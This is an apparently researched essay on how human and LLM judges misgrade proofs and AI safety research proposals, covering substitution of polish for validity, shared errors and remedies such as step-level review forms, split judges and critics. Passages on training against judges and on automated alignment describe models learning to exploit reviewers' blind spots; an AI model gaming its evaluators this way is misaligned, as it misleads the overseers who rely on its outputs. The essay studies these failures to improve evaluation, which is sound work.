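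Liang and colleagues repeated the proof grading with a reference solution, a marking scheme and a 0-to-7 scale. Notes about kindness still raised both Opus models' grades for flawed proofs, and notes about rigor still lowered all five models' grades for strong proofs.

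## Do people and models go wrong in the same way?

Individual cues seem to affect people's and language models' grades in fairly similar ways. An irrelevant equation raised some readers' ratings of a research abstract, and two LLM judges gave higher marks to proofs with denser notation. This similarity in grades doesn't establish that both replace a hard judgment with an easier one, or that they accept the same invalid proofs.

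Similarity in outputs is the easiest kind to test. Researchers can give people and models the same plain and polished proofs and compare their judgments. None of the proof studies described so far did this.

To look for shared errors, one would count how many invalid proofs both judges pass. Suppose a person and a model each pass 40 of 100 invalid proofs. If their errors are unrelated, they should both pass about 16 of them (100 × 0.4 × 0.4). A larger overlap shows that they share errors, but some errors are simply harder to find than others. If 50 proofs contain subtle errors that each judge misses 70% of the time, and 50 contain plain errors that each misses 10% of the time, the expected overlap is

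50 × 0.7² + 50 × 0.1² = 25,

even if the two judges work in completely different ways. It would help to compare this overlap with the overlap between two people.

Models share errors with each other. In Grayzel's test, all three cheap judges passed the same 45 of the 659 invalid proofs. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened with about three proofs. Most of the 45 were substantial attempts with gaps, so their difficulty may explain part of the excess.

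Errors that people and models share are harder to count. If the human graders and the model both miss a flaw, a study that relies on the graders' verdicts treats the model's acceptance as correct.

### Direct comparisons

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), an early comparison, Chen and colleagues altered answers to questions, for instance by adding factual errors, fake references or decorative formatting. Both people and models were susceptible to these changes, though to different degrees. This is evidence that people and models produce similar outputs, but the models are now old and the answers weren't proofs.

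Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, examined which qualities best predict people's choices between two pieces of model-written reasoning. They used 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, and 80 questions from another collection. To measure these qualities, they had three language models score the reasoning on 12 attributes, and they scored a sample themselves.

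Two datasets and four sets of scores gave eight analyses. Correctness was among the five most influential attributes in all eight, completeness in seven and plausibility in five. The researchers defined plausibility as sounding right, whether or not the reasoning is true, which makes it an obvious candidate for a heuristic attribute. However, the correctness scores were imperfect, so plausibility may have predicted people's choices partly because it reflected correctness that those scores missed.

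The study did not measure which reasoning the models preferred. *JudgeProfile* measured models' choices, and the correctness of the final answer again mattered much more than most other attributes. The two studies used different answers and attributes, so they don't show that people and models weigh correctness against plausibility in the same way.

Even close agreement between human and model ratings would not settle whether people and models go wrong in the same way. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually justify LLM judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings, without establishing what those ratings measure. They also cite evidence that models mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. Researchers' instructions sometimes add to the confusion. Three papers that tested LLM judges against the same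 human-rated summaries each gave the judge different instructions about fluency.

Training can also produce similar outputs without a similar process. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judges fine-tuned on human ratings inherit the raters' biases. Suppose teachers give polished proofs half a mark too much because polish is easier to see than validity. A model trained to predict their marks will learn to add the half mark because that makes its predictions more accurate. Adding it would improve the predictions even if the model could check every step perfectly.

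### What substitution could mean for a model

Kahneman's account depends on a division between intuition and reflection that language models are not known to have. Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not monitor anything, so it isn't necessarily reflection in Kahneman's sense.

A more modest definition could be that a model substitutes polish for validity if its verdict changes with the polish while the mathematics stays the same, and if it can identify the invalid step when asked about it directly. The first condition shows that polish affects the verdict, and the second makes it less likely that the model is simply unable to find the error. This definition leaves out the requirement that the substitution happen "without noticing", which nobody has a good way of testing in a model. Even if a model's explanation doesn't mention polish, it may not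 describe how the model reached its grade.

Some of the earlier results come close to meeting the second condition. Judges in the university-level study wrote critiques that identified serious flaws but still gave generous marks, and one small model, when given a marking scheme, credited claims it had rejected without one. These judges behaved a little like the people who kept 10 cents as the price of the ball after learning that it was wrong. But a judge can also notice a flaw and consider it minor, in which case the generous mark would reflect a different standard.

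Researchers could test whether a model's critique affects its grade by editing the critique before the model gives the grade. If replacing "this rule is false for 6" with praise for the same step doesn't change the grade, the model probably wasn't using that part of its critique.

### When the judge can't solve the problem

A judge may also pass bad work because it can't solve the problem itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 business and finance questions, written by finance professionals, and 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Experts labelled 1,200 model-written answers as correct or incorrect. Five LLM judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs containing one of each.

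The researchers also knew which questions each judge had answered correctly when it was the one being tested. The table gives three judges' agreement with the experts, corrected for chance:

| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong, expert reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
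| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

The questions a model gets wrong are probably harder in general, and incorrect answers to them may be harder to spot. But the expert reference restored most of the agreement on these questions, so the judges mainly lacked the right answer.

This suggests inability more than substitution, though the two are hard to separate. Under the theory, substitution is most likely when the target attribute is inaccessible, as it is when a judge can't work out the answer. One possible substitute is "Does this match the answer I would give?" That question works well for a competent judge but badly when the judge's own answer is wrong. GPT-4o's agreement fell further when it had its own wrong answer as a reference. Still, a judge that believes its wrong answer and rejects a different one is making an ordinary mistake,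 like a marker who believes the false rule about products.

In another of the tests, the judges clearly responded to what the reference contained, which counts against the idea that they went only by appearances. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' agreement with the experts was 0.69 with an expert reference, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.50 with a reference from another question. Agreement dropped to 0.21 when Krumdick and colleagues kept the expert reference's style but made its content wrong.

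The models are old, and the results only partly carry over to proofs. A finance question has a final answer that the judge can compare with the reference. The faulty proof that if 6 divides n², then 6 divides n has a correct conclusion, and any leading model could prove it properly. If such a model accepts the faulty proof, it must be for some reason other than being unable to solve the problem. It might be bad at finding errors in other people's arguments, which is a different skill.

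### When judges have to state what they know first

Song and colleagues argue that LLM judges often agree because they rely on the same surface cues. In their main example, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a pitch for a Chinese tutoring company 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10 and praised its professional tone and formatting. Neither mentioned that China had banned this kind of for-profit tutoring in 2021.

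To test their explanation, the researchers made each judge follow a longer procedure. The judge stated background knowledge about the subject, listed biases that might affect its scoring, wrote its own marking scheme and then scored the work. The researchers reasoned that if the original agreement came from shared cues, the procedure should disrupt it.

The average correlation between the judges' scores did fall, from 0.64 to 0.43 for texts by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for texts by Qwen3-235B. Claude lowered its score for the tutoring pitch to 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7. Gemini still gave it 9.9, but now credited it for turning the policy to the company's advantage.

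But the procedure changed two things at once, because the judges both stated their knowledge and wrote separate marking schemes. Two teachers will disagree more about a horror story if one marks it for atmosphere and the other for grammar, however much each knows about the genre.

Further tests by the same researchers mostly support this rival explanation. With entirely separate schemes, the average correlation was 0.239. When the judges shared only the names of five dimensions (content, style, structure, language and creativity) and wrote their own criteria for each, it rose to 0.623. Song and colleagues conclude that shared structure accounts for about 62% of the agreement, which is the increase divided by the final level:

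(0.623 − 0.239) / 0.623 ≈ 0.62.

In another version, Claude carried out the first three stages and the other two judges scored the work with Claude's scheme. Their correlation was 0.61 for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 0.65 for Qwen3-235B's, close to the 0.64 and 0.67 without the procedure. A scheme based on stated knowledge hardly reduced agreement when the judges shared it. But the other two judges hadn't stated their own knowledge, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of that step. The comparison is also rough, because the full procedure gave an average correlation of about 0.48 in the main results but only 0.24 in these further tests.

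Song and colleagues reply to a different objection, that the procedure merely added noise. They note that agreement rose by 0.22 for educational writing and 0.27 for academic writing, but fell slightly for literature. Noise wouldn't produce that pattern, but having each judge write a separate scheme might, because two judges will probably choose similar criteria for an academic abstract but may not for a horror story.

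The tutoring pitch is still a suggestive example of substitution. Claude evidently had the relevant knowledge but used it only after the procedure required it to. But this is one case, chosen as an illustration, and the study had no human verdicts to show which scores were more accurate. The study also didn't cover mathematics, where the judges' schemes might well be similar.

### Errors that survive review

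Shared errors matter most when one judge reviews work that another has already filtered. Suppose a model checks 1,000 invalid proofs, 800 with plain errors and 200 with subtle ones, and catches 95% of the plain errors but only 20% of the subtle ones. It passes 40 proofs with plain errors and 160 with subtle ones, so the share with subtle errors rises from a fifth of the original batch to four-fifths of the proofs that pass.

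Suppose a person then reviews the proofs that passed the model's check. A reviewer with the same strengths and weaknesses as the model would catch 80% of the invalid proofs in the original batch, but only 35% of those that the model passed. A reviewer who catches 80% of both kinds of error would catch 80% in either case. The two reviewers do equally well on the original batch, but the second is far more useful after the model's check.

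Training has a stronger effect than filtering because it also changes the model that writes the proofs. If developers reward a model whenever a judge passes its proofs, the model will tend to produce more of whatever the judge passes, including errors that the judge misses. If the judge favors polished proofs, the remaining errors will appear in polished proofs, and polish will lose its value as evidence of correctness.

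In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this argument to AI systems that do AI safety research. They argue that training on human approval concentrates a system's remaining errors among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones, and that systems with the same training will tend to make the same mistakes.

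A model's errors can be unlike human errors and still be hard for human reviewers to catch. An experienced marker looks for the mistakes students usually make, and may miss a strange error precisely because no student would make it. People and models can therefore miss the same errors when judging solutions, even if they make different errors when writing them.

Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They contrast these with proving a mathematical result, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. That description is fair for a false rule with a counterexample, but less fair for an informal proof with a gap, since mathematicians split evenly over some of those. They also list compelling but false proofs among current models' errors.

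There is little direct evidence for their argument in the grading of proofs. Song and colleagues report one related, preliminary experiment on writing. When they trained a small model on the judges' ordinary preferences, quality peaked after 400 training steps and then declined. With preferences from the longer procedure, quality held up until step 1,200. One would expect this pattern if training had begun to exploit the judges' weaknesses, but the study had no human verdicts, so it is uncertain how well it measured quality.

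Removing the fallible reviewer would change which methods are selected. Anthropic did this in August 2026 with AI agents that looked for ways to correct faults in other models, using objective benchmarks instead of people to test whether each correction worked. The agents' methods could no longer succeed just by persuading a reviewer, but selection could still favor methods that exploit flaws in the benchmarks.

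### From proofs to research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The resulting test has 92 pairs of proposals, and the judge has to say which proposal in each pair a researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched them 60% of the time. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

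Part of the models' difficulty looks like substitution of an easier judgment, whether a proposal answers its question, for a harder one, whether it is good research. The proposals answered questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for, and the instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models' stated reasons rested mainly on how well each answered it 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the questions differed.

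Baig and colleagues also removed the cue by hiding the question, which raised five models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, so that is about three more correct choices per model. Fable 5 rose from 31% to 47%, so it was no longer drawn to the wrong proposal but still did no better than guessing.

A finding about novelty comes closer to the modest definition of substitution. When the researchers asked models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the answers correlated well with the human preferences but not at all with the models' own overall preferences. The models could apparently make a relevant judgment when asked, but did not use it when choosing.

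The comparison with people is less secure than in the proof studies, because here the "correct" answer is a human preference. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs selected because one researcher was confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. According to an AI classification of the recorded discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and another 21% because the researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. These causes resemble the missed errors and differing standards that divide mathematicians, but the researchers have nothing like a counterexample to settle how much novelty should count.

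The researchers may have been substituting too. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, by the calculation of a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE*, whereas the specialists in the university-level study spent roughly 45 minutes on each proof. On Kahneman's account, people correct their first impressions less under time pressure, so a model that disagreed with a hurried researcher might sometimes have been right.

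Other evidence suggests that presentation is a poor guide to the quality of AI research proposals. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with published papers without knowing which were AI-written. The AI proposals trailed the papers least in presentation and most in expected success, so a judge who relied on presentation would underestimate the gap.

Models also look better when experimental results replace human preferences as the standard. *TasteVal* (2026) measured how efficiently models and 24 human experts used computing power while designing and interpreting experiments on eight AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline. This doesn't contradict the poor scores on *TASTE*, because running experiments gives a model feedback that a judge reading a proposal doesn't have.

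## Changing the question put to the judge

When researchers hid the question that a pair of research proposals answered, and changed nothing else, several models got better at choosing the proposal that experts preferred. People who set marking tasks may be able to do something similar for proofs, and Kahneman and Frederick's three conditions for attribute substitution suggest where to start. A new task can make validity easier to assess, make the tempting substitute less available, or help the judge notice and correct the substitution.

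### Asking for the first bad step

A judge can give an overall score from an overall impression. It is harder to rely on that impression when asked to copy out the first step that doesn't follow and explain what is wrong with its justification. In the faulty proof that if 6 divides n², then 6 divides n, that step is the claim that any number dividing a product also divides one of its factors, and neat layout doesn't help a judge find it.

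Asking a judge to name the wrong step also makes a lucky guess less likely to succeed. A judge who rejects a ten-step proof on a hunch and then picks a step at random will name the right one only a tenth of the time. The task therefore exposes judges that reach the right verdict for a bad reason. One small model gave a damaged olympiad solution nearly the correct mark, but based this partly on the false claim that a circle had no room for a third city.

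Asking about the warrant also lets the judge distinguish a missing reason from a false one, which a single score does not show. If the proof contains only "6 divides n × n, so 6 divides n", the judge can report that the reason is missing but that a correct one exists, using the prime factors 2 and 3. The longer version gives a reason, but it is false. Mathematicians who disagree about how much a proof may omit could still agree on such a report, and the marking scheme can specify how many marks to deduct for an omission.

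The main drawback is false alarms, because a judge who has to name an error may invent one. If 2 proofs in 100 are invalid, and a judge finds both errors but also reports one in 5% of the valid proofs, about five of the seven reported errors will be false. The form should offer "none found" as an acceptable answer. False alarms are at least quick to catch, since a second reader has to examine seven steps instead of rereading 100 proofs.

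### Five narrow judges instead of one

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) split the grading among five LLM judges. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 olympiad-level test problems that ask for the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions. One judge compares the final answer with the correct one. The other four look for logical gaps, arithmetic errors, conclusions drawn from a few examples, and decimal approximations used in place of exact values. A solution counts as correct only if all five judges pass it.

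The answer alone did not reliably show whether the reasoning was sound. OpenAI's o1, by now an old model, got 125 of the 200 answers right, but only 16 of its solutions passed all five judges.

Sheng and colleagues first tried a single judge that gave one verdict on the answer and all four kinds of flaw. It agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. The five specialised judges had an average F1 of 0.93. F1 combines precision P, the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right, with recall R, the share of true positives that it finds:

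F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect judge scores 1. The average includes the answer judge, which scored 1.00 on a much easier task, and without it the figure is 0.91. F1 also hides which way a judge errs. The published rates imply roughly these counts for the other four:

| Judge | F1 | Flawed solutions passed | Sound solutions failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reliance on examples | 0.91 | 6 of 42 | 1 of 38 |
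| Logical gaps | 0.96 | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Approximation | 0.96 | 2 of 39 | 1 of 41 |
| Arithmetic | 0.80 | 22 of 32 | 1 of 47 |

(These counts assume that a "positive" verdict means the judge found nothing wrong. That reading fits the arithmetic judge best, since it passed about 93% of solutions in the main test.)

The arithmetic judge missed about two-thirds of the solutions with arithmetic errors. Its F1 was 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 that a judge would have scored by passing every solution. The judge lists the calculations in a solution and writes a short program to test each one. It seems to miss errors because it leaves incorrect calculations off the list. For example, one solution claimed that 0.4 + 0.0294 + 1.6 = 3.1294, when the sum is 2.0294, and the judge never extracted that line.

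The logical-gap judge missed a more worrying case. The problem asked for the smallest C such that x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C whenever x, y and z lie between 0 and 1. The solution assumed "without loss of generality" that y = z = 1, which is unjustified, and found that the expression then ranges from −4/27 to 0. It answered 4/27, which happens to be right (x = 2/3, y = 0 and z = 1 reach it). The judge approved the solution because it had taken the derivatives and checked the endpoints. Even when given a narrow question, a judge can substitute another, as this one did by checking whether the calculus was right instead of whether it settled the problem.

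It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from splitting the task. The single judge had to consider the same four kinds of flaw, so naming them was not enough to produce the improvement. But the specialised judges also had detailed instructions, and the researchers chose a model for each one partly by its results on the same labelled solutions. The choice of model made a large difference, with F1 on logical gaps ranging from 0.50 for GPT-4o mini to 0.96 for o4-mini. Picking the best of eight models on 80 solutions probably overstates how well the chosen model would do on new ones. A fairer test would compare one model's results when given the same instructions all at once and one at a time.

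Splitting the check requires more queries, and false rejections accumulate. Based on the counts above, a sound solution has roughly a 9% chance of failing at least one of the four step judges if their errors are independent. The judges can also miss a flaw that none of them is assigned to check. Sheng and colleagues let solutions use well-known results without proof, so a judge might mistake the false rule about products for Euclid's lemma. For number theory, it would make sense to add a judge that checks only whether each quoted theorem is true as stated.

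### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, replace the question about validity altogether. They show a language model a hard problem with a candidate solution, then ask it to solve a related question whose answer they know. The candidate's score is the model's average success rate,

U(C) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m,

where pⱼ is the share of attempts at related question j that succeed when the model has seen candidate C. The idea is that a correct solution contains a method that carries over to similar problems.

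This is a deliberate proxy, so it isn't attribute substitution. But it needs the same scrutiny as any other cue, because "Does this help?" and "Is this valid?" can have different answers.

Son and colleagues tested scoring by usefulness on 70 research-level problems. Each came with an expert's solution and nine model-written ones, four of them correct, so choosing at random would give a correct solution 50% of the time. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the solutions directly, its top-rated solution was correct 67.2% of the time. Scoring by usefulness with the same model raised this to 76.3%. Both methods used 64 runs per solution, so the gain did not come from extra runs.

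The gain was largest for solutions written by people. When the model judged solutions directly, it rated the expert's correct solution above the average wrong one on 48.6% of the problems, compared with 82.9% under the usefulness score. Son and colleagues suspect that LLM judges give too much weight to length and conventional formatting, while experts write tersely. The judge may instead have been following its prompt, which described high-level arguments as insufficient unless they were explicitly justified. Some of the expert solutions were sketches or pointers to published results.

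The researchers also examined 112 wrong solutions that received above-average ratings from the direct judge but below-average usefulness scores. Eighty left out steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, and 77 contained incorrect reasoning (many had both faults). This sample can reveal errors in direct judging but not in the usefulness score, because it includes only wrong solutions with low usefulness scores.

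The faulty proof about 6 shows how the usefulness score could fail. Suppose the related question is whether 10 must divide n whenever 10 divides n². The false rule about products gives the right answer, yes, as it does for 14, 15 and 30, but it gives the wrong answer for 12. Whether the score exposes the proof therefore depends on who picks the related questions and how. A strong solver might also ignore the bad example and get every question right, and then all candidates would score the same.

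Something like this second problem appeared on easier competition problems, where the smaller GPT-OSS-20B did better when it judged solutions directly. Its top-rated solution was correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the usefulness method. The usefulness method is also expensive, as the researchers paid experts about $600 for each problem with its related questions and solutions. Eight runs per solution came close to the result of 64. A proper test of the proxy would include wrong solutions whose methods work on related questions and correct solutions whose methods don't.

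### Training readers to supply the warrants

One way to make validity more accessible to human judges is to teach them to read proofs differently. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis briefly trained mathematics undergraduates to explain each line of a proof using earlier lines and what they already knew. Loughborough University now offers the training as a booklet that takes about 20 minutes and teaches students to tell a real explanation from a paraphrase or a remark such as "OK, this makes sense".

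In the first experiment, 76 students received either the training or a passage on the history of right-angled triangles. They then read a proof, commented on it line by line and took a comprehension test with the proof still in front of them. The trained students scored 18.2 out of 28 on average and the others 14.2, a difference of about 0.95 standard deviations. The trained students' comments also included about twice as many definitions, theorems and ideas that the proof had left unstated (6.0 against 3.2).

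The second experiment recorded the eye movements of 28 students. Trained students shifted their gaze between lines more often than the control group, even after allowing for reading time, as experienced mathematicians also do. The third experiment took place in ordinary lectures with 107 students, and the benefit was smaller, at 0.41 standard deviations. It was still 0.35 when the students read another proof 20 days later.

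This is good evidence that training improves reading, but the tests measured comprehension and did not require anyone to reject an invalid proof. The training might make some readers too generous. A student who has learned to find a reason for every line may supply the argument through 2 and 3 when the author had the false rule in mind, much as some LLM judges invent missing justifications. The training also did not significantly reduce the number of false explanations. Lancaster University's *Self-Explanation* guide also tells readers to consider questions that arise when new information contradicts their understanding, which is closer to what a marker needs.

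Writing the explanations for the reader seems less effective. Hodds and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who studied a proof with recorded commentary and highlighting retained less than students who studied the plain text. One explanation is that the commentary left students less to work out themselves. Feedback on explanations that learners write themselves may be more promising. In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that self-explanation with feedback from a language model improved the quality of learners' explanations on new calculus problems, though they studied learning, not marking.

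### Removing the cue

The simplest way to stop a judge from relying on the author's reputation is to hide the author's name. For a language model, that includes removing any notes about what the user wants to hear. The experiments on famous names don't show how many false acceptances this would prevent.

Blinding also hides whether an expert or a beginner left a gap in the proof. The form can make up for much of this by naming the course and listing the results students may use without proof.

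Standardising the format is difficult. Someone has to retype the solutions or have a language model convert them, and a model may correct the mathematics as it does so. For example, a model asked to tidy the faulty proof could restrict the rule to primes without saying so. Checking that both versions make the same claims would catch this, but it would add work. The converter can delete phrases such as "clearly", but "by a well-known theorem" shows the marker that the author is citing a result, so replacing it with "cited without proof" would be better than deleting it.

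A uniform format doesn't make markers check the proof, and a polished one may still reassure them. It therefore seems wiser to standardise on a plain format and combine it with a question that directs attention to the steps.

### Postponing the overall grade

A marker's own first impression can also act as a cue. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony propose the Mediating Assessments Protocol to keep such impressions from dominating a decision. The decision makers list the important aspects in advance and score each one separately on its own evidence. They discuss the overall decision only after scoring every aspect, unless they find a fact that settles the matter by itself. According to the NZ Herald, Kahneman said one essential purpose was "basically to delay intuition".

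The protocol grew out of research on job interviews. In the 1950s Kahneman replaced the Israeli army's overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. There is much less evidence for using the protocol in business decisions. Members of one venture capital firm believed it had improved several investments, but Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony say that measuring the effects will take years.

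Markers would have to adapt the protocol, because a good conclusion can't make up for a false step in the way that a recruit's punctuality can make up for being unsociable. The protocol does allow for questions that can settle the decision on their own, and decision makers consider these first. In a proof, whether an inference is valid is such a question for every inference that the conclusion needs.

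Scoring the parts independently also causes trouble when later steps rely on earlier ones, as GPT-5 Mini's partial credit on the cupcake problem showed. A marker could avoid this by judging each inference as if the earlier lines were true, then tracing which conclusions depend on a failed line.

Delaying the verdict may do little by itself for LLM judges, since those in the university-level study stayed generous even when they wrote a critique first. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony prefer not to fix the weights of the separate parts, because they want experienced executives to use informed intuition in the final judgment. A fixed rule seems better for judging validity. If the conclusion depends on a false step, the verdict should be "invalid" whatever the judge's overall feeling.

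### Helping the judge notice the swap

The remaining remedies try to make the judge correct a substitution that has already begun. One is accountability, the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, conclude that it encourages self-critical thinking only when people learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know the audience's views. The audience must also be well informed and interested in both accuracy and how people reached their judgment. People tend to agree with the audience if they know its views, and to defend what they said if they have already committed themselves.

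An exam board could therefore tell markers at the start that a colleague will pick a few of their scripts and ask them how they checked particular lines. Rewarding markers for matching the chief examiner's marks would be riskier, since it invites them to guess what mark the chief examiner would give. Lerner and Tetlock's conclusions come from studies of other kinds of judgment, and it isn't clear what accountability would mean for a language model.

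Markers also need time. Selden and Selden point out that validating a proof is often much longer and more complex than the proof itself. Hodds and colleagues cite work by Weber in which students rarely spent more than two minutes on an argument, and some accepted arguments despite finding a logical flaw in them. More time wouldn't have helped the students who had already found a flaw much, and encouraging people to take longer did little to improve their answers to the bat-and-ball puzzle. Markers should not face a deadline that is too short, but beyond that, telling them how to use their time is probably more useful than giving them more.

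A general warning to beware of first impressions is easy to give but seems weak. Many people kept their answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle even after learning that it was wrong, and such a warning gives them much less information than that. Rewording the instructions to LLM judges can also have little effect. Son and colleagues compared three grading prompts that all asked for an overall verdict, and the resulting rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. A stricter marking scheme barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with experts. Making judges state their knowledge first changed their scores, but the results do not show that they became more accurate.

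Hard-to-read fonts are the best-known failure. The idea was that if easy reading makes a claim feel true, harder reading might make people suspicious enough to think. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles, including the bat and ball, in either a clear font or a faint, small italic one. Of the students given the clear font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those given the faint one. But Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that hard fonts slowed people down slightly but had no effect on the number of correct answers. Hard fonts are an especially bad idea for mathematics, because a marker who can't make out an exponent can't check the step.

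### When errors are rare

A marker who has read 50 sound proofs in a row may stop looking carefully for errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied a similar problem by asking people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Some of this is sensible. Let p be the share of proofs that are invalid, and let c be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed error. Let L be how many times likelier the marker's evidence is if the proof is invalid than if it is valid. The marker minimises the expected cost by rejecting the proof when

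L > c(1 − p) / p.

If the two mistakes are equally bad and 2 proofs in 100 are invalid, the threshold is 98/2 = 49. A vague suspicion won't reach it, so the marker passes the proof.

Planting errors changes p. If the organisers add 18 invalid proofs to the batch, 20 of the 118 are invalid and the threshold falls to 98/20 = 4.9. The original batch would have the same threshold if a missed error were ten times as bad as a false alarm. Planting therefore makes a marker who only wants to be right behave like one who takes missed errors more seriously. If missed errors are no worse than false alarms, the marker will reject too many valid proofs.

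Feedback is an important part of the method. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short periods with many targets and full feedback improved people's thresholds, and that people kept the better threshold when targets became rare again. Several other attempts to shift thresholds failed. A marking team could copy the successful approach with a practice batch every morning instead of planting errors all day.

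Planted errors can also be used to estimate the false acceptance rate during real work. A marker who catches 12 of 18 has an estimated catch rate of 67%, but with so few proofs the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 87%. The estimated catch rate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. At the 45 minutes per proof that specialists spent in the university-level study, reading 18 extra proofs takes 13.5 hours. Someone also has to make sure no planted proof leaves the batch with an approval.

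It is unclear how far the effect carries over to checking proofs, which takes much longer than the seconds needed to search a picture. An LLM judge that grades each proof in a fresh session hasn't just seen a run of sound proofs, though the mix of valid and invalid work in its training might influence its threshold in a similar way.

### A review form for the proof about 6

A conventional form for the proof might look like this:

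> Solution by: (name, year of study)
>
> Is the proof correct, complete and clearly presented? Overall score, 0 to 7:
>
> Comments:

It shows the author, mixes validity with two of its likeliest substitutes and asks for one number. A form that follows the remedies above would be longer:

> The author is taking a first course in number theory and may use Euclid's lemma if they name it.
>
> 1. For each line that draws a conclusion, write down the rule the author relies on.
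> 2. Is each rule true exactly as stated? Write down a case you tried.
> 3. Copy the first line that is false or doesn't follow, or write "none found". Is its reason false, or true but unstated?
> 4. Does the conclusion depend on that line?
> 5. Give a verdict of valid, invalid or unable to decide.
> 6. Mark clarity of presentation separately.

A marker with the faulty proof now has to write out the false rule and then test it on a case. Testing it on 6 and 2 × 3 shows at once that the rule is false, but testing it only on prime numbers doesn't reveal the error. The second item therefore works best when markers know to look for cases in which the rule might fail. A marker who can't check a step can answer "Unable to decide" instead of guessing from appearances.

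The evidence behind these changes is uneven:

| Change | Kind of evidence | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the bad step, splitting the check | Models | Specialised judges of inequality solutions |
| Writing out the warrants | People reading proofs | Comprehension of valid proofs |
| Hiding the author | People and models | Named and unnamed arguments; notes about the user |
| Standardising the format | Inferred | Effects of presentation on ratings |
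| Verdict after the parts | Inferred for people, discouraging for models | Job interviews; critiques written before grades |
| Accountability for the process | Psychology only | Other kinds of judgment |
| Planted errors with feedback | Psychology only | Searching pictures |

Testing the whole form would be fairly easy. Researchers could randomly assign markers the old or new form, include the versions of the proof about 3, 6 and 12 among the scripts, and record how long each marker takes. If the new form reduces false acceptances only by increasing false rejections, raising the pass mark would achieve the same result with less work.

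## Adding critics, debate and formal proof checking

Even with a better review form, the marker has to find the false rule alone. An AI critic, a debate between two models or a formal proof checker can do much of the searching and leave the marker a narrower question, but the marker may still answer an easier one instead.

### Critics that point to an error

A critic is a model that reads a solution and reports suspected errors. For the faulty proof that if 6 divides n², then 6 divides n, a good critique would be "The third sentence is false, because 6 divides 2 × 3 but divides neither 2 nor 3." The marker can confirm this in seconds. A worse critique would say that the proof "contains a fundamental gap in its divisibility argument". This is also true, but it gives the marker no specific claim to check, and it would sound just as convincing if the critic wrote it about the valid proof. The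 marker may then rely on how authoritative the critic sounds. If the critic reports no errors, the marker has to decide how strongly that suggests the proof is correct.

Dekoninck and colleagues added a critic to the grading of the Open Proof Corpus after the judges had graded several hundred proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini supplied summaries that flagged possible gaps, but was instructed not to give a verdict. The judges said that this made them considerably faster and better at detecting errors. To check whether the judges had started deferring to the model, the researchers compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

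That suggests the judges weren't deferring to o4-mini, but it is slightly at odds with what they said. If the summaries had helped them catch many errors that o4-mini had found, their agreement with o4-mini should have risen. Perhaps both effects were small, or perhaps the summaries drew the judges' attention to passages where they found other errors. The mix of problems also changed during the project, which makes a before-and-after comparison less reliable.

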